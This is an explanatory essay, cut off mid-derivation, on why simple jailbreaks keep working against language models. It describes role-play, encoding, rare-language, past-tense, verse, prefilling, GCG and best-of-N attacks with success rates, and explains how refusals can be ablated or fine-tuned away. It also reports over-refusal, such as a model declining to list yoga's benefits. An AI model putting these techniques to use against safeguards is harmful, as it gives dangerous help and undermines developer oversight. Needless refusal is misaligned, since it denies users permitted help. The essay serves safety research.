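# What the growing list of simple jailbreaks implies about how robust AI models can become

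## What is a jailbreak, and what would make a model robust?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to give help its developer trained or built it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, were sharing jailbreaks on social media almost as soon as it came out, and people have kept finding new ones for later models. Many take little technical skill, since a change of wording, language or format can be enough. Jailbreaks have become more dangerous as models have become more capable, because developers now rely on refusals to keep strong systems from helping with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Researchers largely agree that simple jailbreaks keep turning up, but they disagree about why, and therefore about whether people will ever stop finding new ones.

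### How a model comes to refuse

A language model starts out with hardly any tendency to refuse. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. The resulting "base model" continues whatever text it receives, so it often gives a harmful answer to a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B, a small model with published weights. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% for the base model and 2.1% for the safety-trained version.

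Safety training accounts for the difference. Developers show the model examples of good replies, including refusals. Then they have it write its own replies and reward the ones that human raters or another AI model rank highest. This makes a harmful answer much less likely but does not delete what the model learned from the internet.

Companies that run a model on their own servers can add more layers of protection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the measures by whether they act on the training data (leaving dangerous material out), the model itself, or the system around it. Measures that act on the surrounding system include account monitoring and filters, which are often smaller AI models that score the user's message or the draft reply and block what looks harmful. Here, "safeguards" means all of these measures, including safety training.

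The outer layers work only while the company controls the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' systems with their permission. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals too.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give a mild example in *Jailbroken*. They asked Claude v1.3, then Anthropic's newest model, for help cutting down a road sign, and it refused. It answered when they sent the same question in a standard computer encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

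The survey *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak formally. A transformation $T$ turns a harmful request $P$, which the model would normally refuse, into another input, $T(P)$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automatic, decides that the reply to $T(P)$ fulfils the intent of the original $P$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also allows a transformation that changes nothing, so sending the same request again counts as an attack. This can work because language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a model may answer a request it previously refused.

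One harmful answer seldom gets anyone far with a serious crime. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, therefore distinguishes one-off slips from universal jailbreaks, which can get accurate, harmful help repeatedly. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most harmful requests in a domain. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives the example of a string of text that an attacker can append to any question the model would refuse. "Universal" refers to the range of requests, so a universal jailbreak for one company's model may not work on another's.

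An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence, for instance by studying what it blocks and changing the attack in response. A defence can stop every attack that existed when it was built and still fail quickly against an adaptive one.

Most of the evidence about deployed systems comes from red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before others do. Red teams combine manual work by experts with automated search. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed campaign doesn't prove that there is none, because the team may have missed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such misses as a known limitation of the method.

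### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of a set of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts the goals an attacker reaches, not the individual attempts that work. An attacker who fails 49 times on every request and succeeds on the fiftieth try has an ASR of 100%.

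A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries behind it. ASR@N is the attack success rate when the attacker may try N times on each request. If each try on a given request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

and the expected ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all the requests. With $p$ at 1%, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of success. At 392 tries it is 98%.

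The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. Earlier researchers had reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older method. But the newer attack drew 392 answers per request and the older one drew only one, so we can't tell from these success rates which attack was better.

ASR@100 can't be calculated from a single-try rate. Suppose two models each answer 1% of harmful requests on the first try. If the first model has an independent 1% chance of answering any request on each try, it will answer about 63% of them at least once in 100 tries. If the second always answers the same 1% of requests and never answers the rest, its rate will still be 1% after 100 tries.

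A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged, which is a good reason to distrust any rate reported without its judging method. Nguyen and colleagues tested translating requests into languages that are scarce in training data. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when an AI judge scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had merely translated the request back into English.

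### Four meanings of "robust"

People who call a model robust may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim about robustness is that the model rarely fails in ordinary use. That failure rate is an average over the requests people actually send, very few of which use a jailbreak.

The next kind of robustness is resistance to known attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests leading systems against widely accessible jailbreaks for weapons-related domains and offensive hacking. Some systems resisted every family of jailbreak in the test, while others had many weaknesses.

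A much stronger claim is that the model resists *any* attack within a budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Research on image recognition had a natural budget, a cap on how far the attacker may alter each pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks have no such cap, because a model should never produce bomb-making instructions, so the attacker may use any text as input. The budget then has to limit the attacker's tries, money or hours. AISI counts the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is useful but gives only an upper bound on the effort required. If the experts took seven hours, the fastest attack takes at most seven hours of such work, and perhaps much less.

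The strongest claim is that the model never fails, on any input, after any number of tries.

A model can look robust in ordinary use and against known jailbreaks but still be vulnerable to a new one. For example, a hypothetical model complies with plain harmful requests once in 10,000 tries, and its developer has trained it against every public jailbreak until none works better than asking plainly. A tester who sends it 1,000 plain requests, once each, has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Yet a new way of rewording requests works once in a hundred tries.

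| Tries per request | Plain request | New rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 500 | 5% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | practically 100% |

Whether the model is robust within a budget now depends on how many tries the budget allows. The model still holds up fairly well against an attacker who gets one try, but not at all against one who gets 500. The claim that it never fails was false even before anyone found the rewording, because plain requests eventually get through. Real attempts are more complicated, because requests differ in difficulty and attackers learn from their failures.

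In 2023, Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests to Claude v1.3. None got through when sent plainly. Most of the role-play tricks then popular online also failed on every request, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model against them, though one worked on 9%. But every request got through with at least one of the 28 attacks they tested.

### Three readings of the evidence

One explanation is that safety training is shallow. Qi and colleagues argue that it mostly changes the first few words of a reply, teaching the model to open with a refusal but changing little else about its behaviour. Several attacks that look unrelated would then all work by getting the model past those first few words. If so, training that affects more of the reply should weaken many attacks at once, including some unpublished ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this explanation as established.

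A more pessimistic view is that a basic limit makes some failures unavoidable, whatever developers do. The possible inputs are endless, and safety training has more to cover as a model becomes more capable, since it must cover every new language or format the model learns. Rando and colleagues do not claim to prove such a limit, but they argue that ten years of work have left even the small, well-defined problem of altered images largely unsolved, and that jailbreaks are a harder problem.

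They also report the counterargument that language models might have an easier task than image classifiers, because a classifier has to give the right label in every context, while a language model only has to keep certain content from ever coming out. They reply that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, for example as answers to a string of innocent-looking questions.

Wei and colleagues fall between these two views. They suggest that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training and that larger models will not fix them, but they leave open the possibility that instilling values from pretraining onwards could.

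On the third reading, robustness is the amount of effort an attacker needs, which can increase greatly even if every system can still be broken. AISI's results fit this reading naturally. The institute has broken every system it has tested, but the time its experts needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. It attributes such differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences, and very little to how capable the model is. On this view, even a temporary barrier is useful because it gives the rest of society time to prepare. Rando and colleagues object that a system can become harder to break on average while its worst case barely improves, and that complicated, secretive defences make it hard to check whether this has happened.

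The three readings lead to different expectations:

| | Training is shallow | There is a basic limit | Robustness is a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tricks | Most exploit a few old weaknesses, and fixing a weakness also stops tricks not yet found | New kinds keep appearing, however many weaknesses developers fix | They keep appearing, but each takes more skill and time to find |
| Repeated attempts | After deeper training, extra tries gain little | Success keeps climbing with more tries, because the chance per try never reaches zero | Success still climbs, but the attacker needs many more tries |
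| Combinations | Deeper training disables a combination along with its parts | Combinations multiply faster than anyone can train against them | Single tricks stop working first, and attackers have to stack several |
| Progress over time | Large drops across many kinds of attack when the training method changes | Gains that level off above zero | Rising cost, fastest where defenders spend most |

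Robustness can have a basic limit and still be a matter of how much effort an attack takes. Suppose that no training can push the chance of success per try below one in a million. A model at that limit will still fail eventually, but an attacker will need a million tries on average, or about 50,000 accounts if the company closes each one after 20 suspicious requests. A basic limit is harder to reconcile with the view that jailbreaks come from shallow training, at least if that view holds that better training would eliminate them. We can test whether shallow training is the cause by checking how many kinds of attack a single repair stops. If one change in training stops attacks that its designers never saw, the attacks had a common cause. If every family of tricks needs its own repair, defenders are adding robustness piece by piece.

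## How do simple tricks work, and is safety training shallow?

Most simple jailbreaks either pit the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse, or put a request in a form that safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues named these failure modes "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalisation" in 2023, and researchers still use these categories to sort new tricks.

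### Two ways for safety training to fail

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can make these goals conflict. Suppose the user makes a harmful request and asks for a reply that opens with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction about the opening is harmless in itself, so the model's training favours following it. After that opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because people who agree enthusiastically seldom decline in the next sentence.

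Wei and colleagues checked this explanation with control experiments on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Asking for an agreeable opening worked on 22% of their 32 harmful requests, while asking for a neutral greeting worked on only 6%, close to the 3% for plain requests. Telling the model to avoid the usual language of refusals worked on 25%, but reversing those rules worked on none. The sample is small (22% is seven requests), but the controls suggest that the content of the instructions matters, not just the extra text.

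Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers far more languages, formats and styles than safety training does. A model can therefore interpret requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main encoding attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% to Claude v1.3. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable to this attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller OpenAI model. The attack worked on only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model couldn't decode them.

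This is one reason Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem. Another is that the conflict between goals is built into the training method. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, it penalised the model for drifting too far from the base model, so the safety objective conflicted with habits from pretraining at every step. But the researchers could confirm their account only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data.

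### The main tricks since 2022

Role play, in which the user casts the model as a character without rules, was among the first tricks to spread widely. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions that nest one fictional world inside another. The most effective role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude v1.3 resisted most role play, but it also refused a harmless question in the same form, so it had apparently learned to reject the format rather than to recognise harm.

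Other early tricks disguised the text. Besides encodings, people misspelled sensitive words, split them into pieces or drew them as pictures made of characters. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (October 2023) showed that translating a request could be enough. Requests in Zulu or Scots Gaelic got harmful answers nearly half the time, compared with less than 15% in widely written languages and less than 1% in English. These rates may overstate how well the attack works, since few of a similar trick's successes still counted when Nguyen and colleagues applied a stricter judge.

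A user can also fill the prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers, so that the model continues the pattern. Researchers described this in 2023, and a team at Anthropic published a version with many examples, called many-shot jailbreaking, in April 2024. In gradual escalation, the user starts with innocent questions and approaches the harmful one over several turns. Russinovich and colleagues described a well-known version, Crescendo, in 2024. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that Crescendo sometimes ended with a question about the past, and found that asking about the past often worked without the earlier turns (*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, 2024).

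A more recent trick is to write harmful requests as verse. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and had a language model turn 1,200 others into verse. They sent each poem once to 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Their results show that a change of style alone could still jailbreak leading models in late 2025. The size of the effect is uncertain because their judges could count a reply as unsafe merely for going along with the request, and because the paper gives the largest gain over prose as 18 times in one place and three times in another.

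| Trick | Tested on | Success rate | Measured by | Likely failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | GPT-4, 2023 | 75% for the best prompt | Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives |
| A few examples in the prompt | GPT-4, 2023 | 53% | Wei and colleagues | Both |
| Encodings | GPT-4, 2023 | 34% | Wei and colleagues | Mismatched generalisation |
| Rare languages | GPT-4, 2023 | about 79% with several languages | *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | Mismatched generalisation |
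| Past tense | GPT-4o, 2024 | 57% on the first try, 88% within 20 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Mismatched generalisation |
| Verse | 25 models, 2025 | 62% for hand-written poems, about 43% for automatic ones | Bisconti and colleagues | Mismatched generalisation |

The studies used different requests and judges, so the table can't be used to rank the tricks. Examples in the prompt and gradual escalation seem to fit both failure modes. They create a pattern that a text predictor tends to continue, and they produce the kind of long, unusual conversation that safety training may rarely include.

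### The past-tense result

The past-tense trick is the clearest example of a gap in safety training, because the request still names the harmful act in ordinary English. The only change is that it asks how people did it in the past.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one up to 20 times. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for plain requests to 88%. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 0% to 53%, and on Meta's Llama-3 8B from 0% to 27%. With a stricter judge, the rate on GPT-4o was 65%. The trick worked best on topics such as hacking and fraud and worse on harassment and disinformation, perhaps because those requests contain more words that reveal they are harmful.

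Part of the rise came from having 20 tries, but tense mattered too. With the same number of tries, future-tense rewrites worked for 61% of the requests on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models treat questions about history as less harmful.

They also compared the trick with an older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Strings that other researchers had found on a different model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Under the same judge, putting requests in the past tense worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently made GPT-4o resistant to a known attack without making it more resistant to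 a new one.

This gap was easy to repair. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, training the finished model a little further on new examples. These were ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, each rewrite paired with a refusal. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Success of the past-tense trick | Harmless requests refused |
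|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

So the model could learn to refuse these requests, including ones it hadn't seen. But the repair that fully worked also made the model refuse seven times as many harmless requests. The researchers expect that more data would improve this trade-off. They tested the repaired model only on present-tense and past-tense requests, so we don't know whether it also became more resistant to harmful requests written in verse or rare languages.

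The gap was still there a year later. In a joint exercise, OpenAI (2025) tested the trained-in safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, after Anthropic had relaxed some of its outer filters. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that both models were particularly vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, generally resisted jailbreaks better, though OpenAI found that its automatic grader's errors explained some of the difference.

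Reasoning did not prevent these jailbreaks in 2024. Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense worked for 78% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, although its answers were often less useful to an attacker. Summaries of its reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but it answered anyway because the question was about history. This complicates the label "mismatched generalisation", because at least in these cases the model detected the possible harm but misjudged how to respond.

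### Training that changes only the first few tokens

Gaps in coverage don't explain why a model that has begun a harmful answer so rarely stops. Qi and colleagues trace this to where in a reply safety training has its effect. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each token in light of all the earlier ones. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

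$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{2},h_3,\ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the second factor is close to one. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests but readily continues the answer if anything gets it past the first token.

Qi and colleagues present evidence that real models come close to this. The safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of harmful requests. When they started the base model's reply with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from more than two thirds to as little as 2.1%, and the rate for Gemma-7B's base model fell to as little as 1.0%. Nearly all of the measured safety could therefore come from making a few opening words more likely.

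They then checked whether safety training had taken this shortcut. They compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model and the base model at each position in a set of harmful answers, using KL divergence, a standard measure of difference. The two models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

The natural attack, called prefilling, is to write the start of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and some companies' interfaces have allowed it too. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B completed it in 42.1% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

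Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example replies don't normally begin a harmful answer and then break off. When the model is trained with rewards on its own replies, it soon opens with a refusal nearly every time, so the training almost never penalizes what it would have written after a harmful start.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. In the usual training on example replies, the push on a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If a later token has a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is already under way, the push is 0.05. They prove that training will concentrate on the early tokens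 if the base model becomes nearly certain of the later ones. They measured later probabilities of only around 0.5 in two Llama models, so the effect in practice is weaker than in the proof.

The best evidence that shallowness causes jailbreaks comes from an experiment that changed it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. Prefilling 40 tokens then worked 4.5% of the time. Two attacks that weren't in the examples also became less effective, as the shallowness explanation predicts. GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the success rate of sampling many replies with varied settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. But all three attacks work by getting past the opening refusal, and the experiment didn't test attacks that use encodings or changes of tense.

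*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) confirms the weakness on much newer models. It tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six providers, using 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models agreed. For nearly all of the large recent models, at least one prefill worked on almost every request. Several models refused most requests when they received them the same number of times without a prefill, so repeated attempts don't explain the result. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The attack success rate was lowest, at 75%, on Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, but prefills designed for a particular reasoning model raised success further.

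Lyu and colleagues also correct the original account. When they inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and let the model continue, it could switch to a harmful answer even after a long, safe opening. Protecting more of the opening tokens wouldn't fix this, since a model tends to continue whatever text comes just before, anywhere in a reply. They think a robust model must be able to recover from harmful text at any point.

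Models may already have some of what they need to do that. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn at later points in harmful answers and examined the model's internal state. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly that state separated harmful from harmless text, yet the model kept writing. Safety training also doesn't have to stop at the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) and *SAVeR²* (2026) both report training methods whose effect persists far into the reply.

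### One direction for refusal

Safety training may also be shallow in its effect on the model's internal workings. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction in this space largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters.

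To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's internal states across 128 harmful instructions and across 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the averages. When they erased this component from the model's internal states, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Because they changed the component and observed the effect, the result is more than a correlation. They also found that GCG strings suppress the same component, which connects this internal mechanism to an attack that uses only text.

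Permanently erasing the direction gave a success rate of 78% to 84% on three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On Llama-2 7B, the rate was 79.9%, but only 22.6% when the model received its default standing instructions, which tell it to be safe. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something besides the one direction must have supported refusals in the Llama-2 models when the instructions were present.

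Later studies found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and replies that a question lacks necessary information. Each kind had its own direction, and some were almost at right angles to each other. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more often whether or not a request was harmful. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused other kinds of request about 30% to 50% of the time.

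So the original claim is too simple as a description of refusal in general, but the practical finding has mostly held up for harmful requests. That doesn't mean safety training is only a thin layer on top of the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that finding a small component that controls some refusals shows those refusals are modular, not that safety as a whole is an added filter. A compact mechanism could in principle be reliable if every harmful request activated it.

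A jailbreak can keep the refusal mechanism from activating without keeping the model from noticing harm. *Minionese* (2026) reviews 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused, so only the connection between the two had failed.

### How easily fine-tuning removes refusals

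Fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model, Llama-2-7B, on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to its weights, and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. When they repeated the attack with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate after fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. This fits their explanation well, although the penalty helps only where the company controls the fine-tuning.

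Training on harmless data can weaken refusals too. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to summarise conversations, it gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the test requests.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals almost entirely from small open-weight models by fine-tuning them on as few as ten harmful examples. They also fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' own services, at an average cost of about $50 per run. The resulting models gave detailed answers to nearly any harmful request. Newer models were no safer, and some seemed more vulnerable. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better when used in fine-tuning, which suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit related weaknesses.

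One explanation is the amount of data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a theoretical argument by Ji and colleagues that a model trained on a huge dataset and then on a small one tends to revert towards what it learned from the huge one when it is trained further. Safety training uses far less data than pretraining, so by this argument further training weakens the safety training.

These results matter a great deal for anyone who releases a model's weights, but they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because an attacker who can change the model has far more power than one who can only send it prompts. Developers add many other behaviors late in training, such as a polite tone or a preferred format, and fine-tuning might remove those just as fast. To show that safety training is unusually shallow, researchers would have to compare how quickly fine-tuning removes safety and these other behaviors.

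### Depth measured in layers

An October 2026 study uses "depth" in yet another sense, to mean how many of a language model's layers process each token. Some systems save computing time by producing the output from a middle layer. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) tested whether these early exits change a model's vulnerability. They added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 to two 32-layer Llama models without changing the original weights, then ran GCG at each exit on 50 requests from each of two benchmarks.

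| Output taken after | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 2–4% | 36–46% |
| Layer 21 | 12% | not stated |
| Layer 32 (full model) | 28% | 44–54% |

Llama-3 was much harder to attack at the early exits, while Llama-2 was already vulnerable there. Najmuldeen and Mousavi suspect that Llama-3's early exits were safer mainly because they were less capable. On a broad knowledge test, the exit after layer 15 scored 31%, half the full model's 62%. The exit after layer 18 fits this explanation less well. It scored 61% on the same test, yet the attack succeeded on only 0% to 12% of requests. However, this exit did worse than the full model on other tests. The researchers call their findings associative, and they used only one attack.

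The study shows that where a model's vulnerability arises can differ greatly even between two generations of one model family. It doesn't settle whether safety training affects only the first few tokens, because a model could run every token through all its layers and still have learned to refuse only at the start of a reply.

### Shallow training or endless gaps?

The evidence that safety training is shallow, in the sense of mainly affecting the first few tokens of a response, is strong, at least for open-weight models. This shallowness explains well why prefilling works, and it helps to explain why a model that has begun to comply seldom stops. It doesn't explain why a model would *start* to answer a harmful request written as a poem or as a question about the past. For those tricks, the evidence suggests that safety training missed some kinds of input, and it is doubtful whether that makes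 the training shallow. Developers may have missed them because their methods are poor, in which case better methods could cover them. But we would also expect to keep finding such gaps if there were a basic limit, so that training always missed some kind of input.

Claude v1.3 resisted role play but not encodings, GPT-4o resisted old GCG strings but not requests rephrased in the past tense, and leading models in 2025 still failed on requests written in verse. This history could mean either that the gaps are endless or that developers kept repairing single tricks with the same shallow method, which would leave the underlying weakness in place however many tricks they repaired.

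Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are inevitable, partly because no training set can cover everything. But incomplete coverage doesn't by itself make jailbreaks inevitable, because models generalise beyond their training data, which is why they are useful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages, and in their own experiment refusals carried over to new past-tense requests. We need to know how far a lesson about one kind of trick carries over to *other* kinds.

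Researchers could measure this by training copies of one model on different numbers of trick classes. One copy might train on role play only, and another on role play and encodings. They would then test every copy on classes that none of them had seen. Independent red teams should invent some of these classes after the training is finished, since the researchers might otherwise choose training examples that happen to resemble the test. All copies would need the same number of training examples. They would also need to refuse harmless requests at the same rate, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. Attackers would get the same amount of time and number of tries against each copy.

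Let $U(k)$ be the success rate on unseen classes after training on $k$ classes. If the tricks share a cause that training can fix, $U(k)$ should fall towards zero as $k$ grows, and a copy with deeper training but no examples of tricks should also improve. If each region needs its own repair, $U(k)$ should stay roughly level, however low the success rate falls on the classes used in training. Qi and colleagues' experiment is a small version of this test. It suggests a shared cause, but only for attacks that target the opening of a reply. The past-tense repair was tested only on new requests within one class, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

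A flat curve wouldn't prove a basic limit, because a different training method might still bring it down. The case for a limit would be much stronger if $U(k)$ levelled off at a similar height under several very different methods and for models of different sizes. Researchers should also record how long red teams take to invent each new class. If that time keeps growing while $U(k)$ stays above zero, attackers still get through but need more effort to do so.

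To help explain the result, researchers could look inside the model and check, for each class of trick, whether it still represents the request as harmful when it complies. If it does, as Zhao and colleagues found for some jailbreaks, a single fix that ties refusal more firmly to that representation might stop many tricks, including new ones. If the representation disappears when a request is written in verse, a rare language or some later format, developers would have to teach the model to recognise harm in each format separately.

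## Why does trying again and again succeed?

A best-of-N attack exploits the randomness in a model's replies by sending random variations of the same request until one succeeds. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works. The success rate rises with the number of tries, regularly enough that researchers can partly predict it.

### What best-of-N attacks achieve

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of each one while keeping it readable. They sent a model up to 10,000 variations of each request and stopped at the first harmful reply. An AI judge flagged possible successes, and the researchers checked every flagged reply by hand.

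Within 10,000 tries, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time. It succeeded on about half the requests or more on all eight models tested. When the researchers sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once, in plain form, only 0.6% got through. More than half of the gain came in the first 100 tries, which succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o and 41% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those 100 tries cost $9 on GPT-4o. Similar attacks worked when the researchers put requests in images or speech and varied features such as the font or pitch.

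Randomly varying a request works much better than repeating it unchanged. On three leading models, 500 varied tries succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 identical ones. The researchers also ran the attack at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most likely next word. This removes nearly all the randomness from the reply, but the success rate for text requests fell by at most 28 percentage points because the input still varied.

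The researchers found no pattern that separated the variations that worked from those that failed. When they sent a successful input again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. The attack seems to succeed by chance rather than by finding reliable weaknesses. It works on most requests, but an attacker has to run a new search for each harmful answer.

Hughes and colleagues found that they could describe the results for many models with one formula:

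$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that still fail, so that share shrinks as a power of the number of tries. If $b$ is 0.3, ten times as many tries halve it. The researchers fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries on text requests and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models where the attack's final success rate was high.

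### Why the average follows a power law

A power law is strange here, because the chance of failing every try at a *single* request should fall exponentially, which is much faster. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent tries all fail is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$ when $p$ is small. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data from the best-of-N experiments and confirmed that each request followed an exponential curve. When models had many attempts at maths problems, failure also fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law on average.

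The average falls more slowly because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones get through early, which leaves the attacker with harder and harder ones. After $N$ tries, the requests that have not got through are roughly those with $p$ below $1/N$. If their share of all requests shrinks as a power of $1/N$, the average follows a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove this in both directions. Their first theorem assumes that, for values of $p$ near zero, the density of requests is close to $Cp^{b-1}$, where $C$ and $b$ are positive constants. Averaging the exponential failure rate over this density gives

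$$\int_0^\infty e^{-pN}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large $N$, then,

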